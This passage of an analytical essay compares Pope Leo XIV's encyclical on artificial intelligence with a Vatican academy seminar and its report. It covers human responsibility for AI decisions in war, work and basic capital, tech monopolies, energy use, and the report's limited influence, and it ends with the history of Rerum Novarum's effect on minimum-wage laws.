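| End monopolies and widen access to technology | Goes further in principle, but offers fewer remedies | 67, 71–72, 107–110 |
| Make data centres use less energy | Softens it | 67, 84, 101 |

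### Human authority and war

The pope and the seminar's speakers largely agree on human authority. In paragraph 105, Leo XIV adds that responsibility should be clear at every stage, from the people who design a system to those who rely on it for a decision. Someone must be able to justify the decision, and others must be able to challenge it and get any harm put right. A rejected job applicant could then hold to account both the recruiter who approved the software's advice and the managers who chose the software.

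In paragraph 198 he goes further than the speakers and forbids leaving lethal "or otherwise irreversible" decisions to artificial systems. "Otherwise irreversible" covers sending an email as well as amputating a leg, and he gives no test for telling which irreversible decisions need a person. He leaves out neuro-rights and proposes no new right to protect the brain, though in paragraphs 170 and 171 he criticises addictive design and the use of personal data to predict and influence behaviour, and asks for limits on intrusive technology.

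His rules for war are more precise. In paragraph 199 he requires an identifiable chain of responsibility, enough time for moral judgement, and the protection of civilians. In paragraph 200 he requires that people be able to reconstruct how any system used in war reached a decision. These rules cover software that recommends targets as well as weapons that fire by themselves, so they would have applied to Maven, though a treaty on autonomous weapons probably wouldn't have. If the American military had kept records of how its systems reached decisions and opened them to investigators, outsiders might know whether AI contributed to the strike on the school in Minab.

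O'Connell's proposal to turn military AI from attack to defence gets little support from Leo XIV, who warns in paragraph 183 that people can quickly convert what they created for defence into a means of attack. He prefers to restrict the use of force in general. In paragraph 192 he describes the "just war" theory, the traditional Catholic account of when war is permissible, as "now outdated", while keeping the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". Nothing on record from the seminar goes that far. Calling the theory outdated creates a difficulty, because it was the Church's main tool for deciding what counts as legitimate defence, and governments under attack still have to decide that.

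Pope Leo XIV shares the seminar's wish to end the AI arms race, and explicitly applies it to companies as well as armies. He uses "disarming" AI to mean freeing it from a contest for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets. He admitted at the presentation that the word was strong and said he had chosen it to attract attention.

He is much less specific about how to stop the race. The seminar's participants wanted binding rules and a way to enforce them, while in paragraph 200 he asks for a "shared framework", partly at the international level. In paragraph 226 he supports deep reform of the United Nations without describing it. When each state gains by racing, moral condemnation helps only if leaders care about it, since it neither makes cheating easier to detect nor punishes it. He also doesn't take up the ban on developing superintelligence that *Fraternity in the age of AI* had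 asked him to support, although in paragraph 106 he argues for sometimes adopting AI more slowly.

Schirch's hopes for AI in public deliberation don't appear in the encyclical either. In paragraph 132, Leo XIV acknowledges that digital tools could foster dialogue and participation, but he mostly writes about disinformation. When he discusses peacemaking later, he has in mind diplomats who negotiate and people who spend time with strangers and migrants.

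### Work, income and ownership

The encyclical comes closest to the seminar's wording on the subject of work. In paragraph 155, Leo XIV calls for new cooperation between political leaders, labour organisations, business and the scientific community to agree quickly on rules and protections. The seminar's participants had named the same four groups.

Leo XIV goes further in paragraph 156, where he says that an employer that introduces AI should also take "verifiable measures" to protect jobs, retrain workers and let them participate. A supermarket that installed automatic checkouts might have to show how many cashiers it had moved to other work. The encyclical doesn't specify who would check or what would happen to an employer that did nothing, but a union could fairly easily turn the passage into a contract clause.

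The pope is less supportive of payments. He mentions neither universal basic income nor universal basic capital, a share in income-producing assets for everyone. In paragraph 149 he accepts that financial help for the poor is sometimes necessary in emergencies, but insists that it "cannot become the sole response", because the goal is for people to live with dignity through their own work. This stops short of rejecting basic income, since a universal payment isn't emergency help and most supporters don't want it to replace jobs. In paragraph 153 he also favours progressive redistribution and "new rights of access to essential goods", which could include a right to some income. But he denies in the same paragraph that any universal solution exists and looks to national and local measures, which fits poorly with a single scheme for everyone.

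The Berggruen Institute has read the encyclical as an endorsement of universal basic capital, and two passages give this reading some support. In paragraph 67, Leo XIV applies the universal destination of goods, the principle that the earth's goods are for everyone, to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, infrastructure and data. This establishes for Catholics that the principle covers things people make as well as things they find in nature. In paragraph 162, he argues that justice concerns every phase of economic activity and can't wait until the economy has produced its wealth. Berggruen and Gardels make a similar argument for "pre-distribution", which gives people assets before those assets produce income.

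But a government could provide the "sharing and access" requested in paragraph 67 without making anyone an owner. It could fund a model that anyone may download, for example, or require a company to license a medical patent cheaply. When Leo XIV discusses capital directly, in paragraph 160, he worries that income from it may replace income from work. He recommends that banks turn savings into credit for businesses that create jobs, not that everyone own some capital.

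Leo XIV's summary of *Rerum Novarum* in paragraph 30 leaves out Leo XIII's wish for as many people as possible to become owners. It lists fair wages, workers' associations and the social role of private property. Gardels relies on the passage about ownership, and a pope who wanted to endorse universal basic capital would have had good reason to repeat it. A Catholic politician could defend the policy from the principles of Leo XIV's encyclical, but the encyclical does not endorse it.

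### Power and the environment

Leo XIV's treatment of large technology companies is probably his most original use of Catholic principles. Subsidiarity, the rule that larger bodies shouldn't take over what smaller ones can do, has usually been used to limit the state. In paragraph 71, he argues that the major companies are the highest level in digital life because they control the conditions of everyday life. If a platform changes its rankings and a village bakery disappears from local search results, the baker now has grounds under this principle to complain about the platform. Leo XIV wants independent checks, transparent algorithms, fair access to data and a way to appeal.

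He also wants people to treat data as a common or shared good, since many people contribute to it. Paragraph 178 applies this to health data from poor regions, which outsiders often collect in the name of aid or research and can then use to decide where medicines and investment go. These passages go beyond the seminar's request for open markets, because firms in a competitive market could still take a clinic's records without giving its patients any say.

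The encyclical is less useful to a competition authority. Leo XIV refers to "the new monopolies of AI" and wants to free technology from monopolistic control, but he doesn't discuss mergers, exclusive contracts or public computing. Acemoglu thinks the pope should have gone further, and he wants concrete policies as well as moral appeals.

The environment gets the least attention. In paragraph 101, Leo XIV notes that AI needs enormous amounts of energy and water, and calls for more sustainable technology. The seminar's participants wanted data centres to use less energy, which is a stronger demand because greater efficiency may not lower total use. Leo XIV sets a stricter standard in paragraph 84, where he says progress isn't real if it benefits some people by degrading ecosystems or shifting costs onto the most disadvantaged. A regulator could use that against a data centre that burns gas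 next to a poor neighbourhood. But in paragraph 109 he also asks for universal access to technology, and he doesn't explain how to provide it without more data centres.

### Did the report influence the pope?

1440, a website that collects facts from other outlets, describes the encyclical as "written with the advice of" the academy and credits the radio programme Science Friday. In its introduction, the programme said only that scientists and other experts advise the pope "on issues like AI". Its guest was Marcelo Suárez-Orozco, an anthropologist who belongs to the academy and has led its conferences on AI. When the host asked whether any of his work had made it into the encyclical, he replied, "I don't get to lobby in that sense," and explained that the academies respond to the pope's concerns. He didn't claim that the academy had advised on the text or seen a draft.

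The academy has ways to reach a pope. Suárez-Orozco told Science Friday that Pope Francis attended its meetings several times, asked questions and sometimes talked with members on the side. Molly Kinder, a researcher who has taken part in the academy's work, explains in Brookings' *The moral dimension of AI for work and workers* that its two-day workshops exist to give the Vatican the best available knowledge on topics it has chosen. Some of what scholars told the Vatican about AI over the years very likely reached the people who worked on the encyclical, but such influence is almost impossible to trace to one document.

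The main text of the encyclical never names the academy or its report. In paragraph 23, Leo XIV quotes John Paul II on why the Church needs the social sciences, which was also John Paul II's reason for founding the academy. Paragraph 97 acknowledges authoritative work on AI by others, including Church bodies, and its footnote lists earlier Church texts. A citation of the report in that footnote would prove only that the drafters knew of it.

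Ideas that the pope was unlikely to get from anywhere else are a better test of the seminar's influence. Its most distinctive proposals were universal basic capital, O'Connell's proposed shift from attack to defence, and the merger of existing efforts into one enforceable framework. Leo XIV left out or weakened each of them.

Most of what the pope and the seminar share comes from an older source, the Vatican's doctrinal note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, which had already argued that people must take responsibility for what machines do. On the arms race, the pope seems to have influenced the scholars rather than the reverse, since the German gaming site Mein-MMO summarised the participants as reinforcing his criticism. The seminar's organisers had also worked from his message of June 2025, so it is not surprising that their conclusions overlap with his encyclical.

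The four groups in paragraph 155 are the best evidence on the other side. Scientists are the unusual addition, and Béliz had argued for including universities. But anyone writing about AI and work might have thought of inviting scientists.

The dates also make it unlikely that the report itself had much effect, since the academy released it only 113 days before Leo XIV signed the encyclical. A 42,300-word encyclical needs drafting, theological review and translation into several languages, so much of it probably existed by January. The October seminar had a better chance of influencing the pope than the 14-page report it produced.

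### The commission and the report's reception

The academy can now take part more directly through the Vatican's Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which brings together several Vatican departments. The academy was represented at the commission's first meeting, on 17 June 2026. A representative can object to a plan while officials are still discussing it, whereas a report has influence only if somebody chooses to read it. However, the academy is only one participant among several, and the departments have their own responsibilities and staff.

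The commission's president, Cardinal Michael Czerny, has followed the encyclical closely. Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of ‘new forms of slavery’ in AI age* reports that he urged people to teach the young a love of truth and intellectual humility. Slavery is a major theme of the encyclical but barely appears in accounts of the seminar. In paragraph 173, Leo XIV describes the poorly paid workers who label data and filter disturbing material, and the children who crush ore for computer parts. In paragraph 176, he asks pardon on the Church's behalf for taking so long to condemn slavery.

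The pope returned to human authority in his speech of 30 October 2026. The Vatican convened another meeting in 2026, which led to the Rome Declaration. According to Religion Watch's *On/File*, the declaration warns that a handful of governments and companies increasingly control the most advanced AI, along with the computers and data behind it, and have little incentive to cooperate. Cardinal Baldassare Reina, the vicar general of Rome, insisted at the meeting that matters of life and death must stay under meaningful human control. The seminar's participants would agree with both points, but so would any reader of the encyclical, so the declaration isn't evidence that the report had an effect.

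The report was meant to start a public discussion, but it seems to have received very little attention. Journalists covered the seminar when it took place, and so did even gaming websites. No detailed public review of the January document is easy to find, and no government or company appears to have cited it as a reason for a decision, though some officials may have used it privately.

The Vatican put far more effort into the encyclical. In Open Forum's *How the Pope took on AI*, a scholar of papal social teaching who had been helping with the Church's worldwide listening exercise describes being unexpectedly asked to help launch the encyclical. The academy may also care more about its meetings than its documents. Kinder told Brookings that she had been invited to another Vatican workshop in autumn 2026.

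### What *Rerum Novarum* changed

Less than a year may be too soon to judge the proposals, because *Rerum Novarum* took decades to affect the law. In paragraph 155 of the Holy See's text, Leo XIV says that the unions, cooperatives and welfare organisations that grew out of the *Rerum Novarum* tradition played a decisive part in improving labour legislation. A pope isn't a neutral judge of an earlier pope's success, but some of the history supports him.

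For example, John Ryan, a priest and economist, used *Rerum Novarum* in his 1906 book *A Living Wage* to argue that workers have a right to a wage they can live on. Edwin O'Hara, a priest in Portland, Oregon, who had studied under Ryan, then led a campaign that investigated what women earned in the state's shops and factories. In 1913 Oregon passed the first American minimum wage law with penalties for employers who broke it. It covered women and minors, and O'Hara chaired the commission that set the rates. An employer challenged the law, but the Supreme Court split evenly in 1917, which left it in force. A national minimum wage followed in 1938, 47 years after the encyclical.

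The link is less certain in Australia. In 1907 the judge H. B. Higgins ruled that a manufacturer of harvesting machines had to pay its workers enough for "frugal comfort", and his decision became the basis of the country's minimum wage. English translations of *Rerum Novarum* use very similar words about wages. Higgins wasn't a Catholic, though, and historians have debated whether he took the idea from Leo XIII or from the wider labour movement.

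Much labour law also came before *Rerum Novarum*. Britain limited children's hours in textile factories in 1833, and Germany introduced compulsory sickness insurance in 1883. The encyclical probably mattered most to Catholics who wanted to join the labour movement but feared it was socialist. Even after it was published, German Catholics argued for years about whether they could belong to unions with Protestants, until Pius X agreed in 1912 to tolerate it.

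The encyclical's broad principles helped in Oregon because O'Hara could apply them to local conditions. But he also had a parish, a survey of wages and a legislature willing to act. Leo XIV recognises that AI makes this slower route harder to rely on. He writes in paragraph 155 that unions and cooperatives are no longer enough on their own, and he wants new protections to come rapidly.

The academy's report could in principle help with that, because experts can be more specific than popes. Leo XIV says in paragraphs 24 and 26 that social teaching isn't a collection of technical solutions and that no single answer suits every country, so he probably wouldn't have put universal basic capital in an encyclical even if he liked the idea. Scholars can recommend a particular fund or tax, and withdraw the recommendation if it fails, without the Church having to revise its teaching.

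This freedom comes with a much smaller audience and no claim on anyone's obedience. Religion Watch reports that Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics who took part in the meeting behind the Rome Declaration, estimated that he might reach a million people and the pope two billion. O'Hara could tell Catholic employers that a pope had required a living wage, but a priest who campaigns for a basic income today can tell them only that some experts at the Vatican recommended it. An employer can quote the pope's own words in paragraph 149 in reply.
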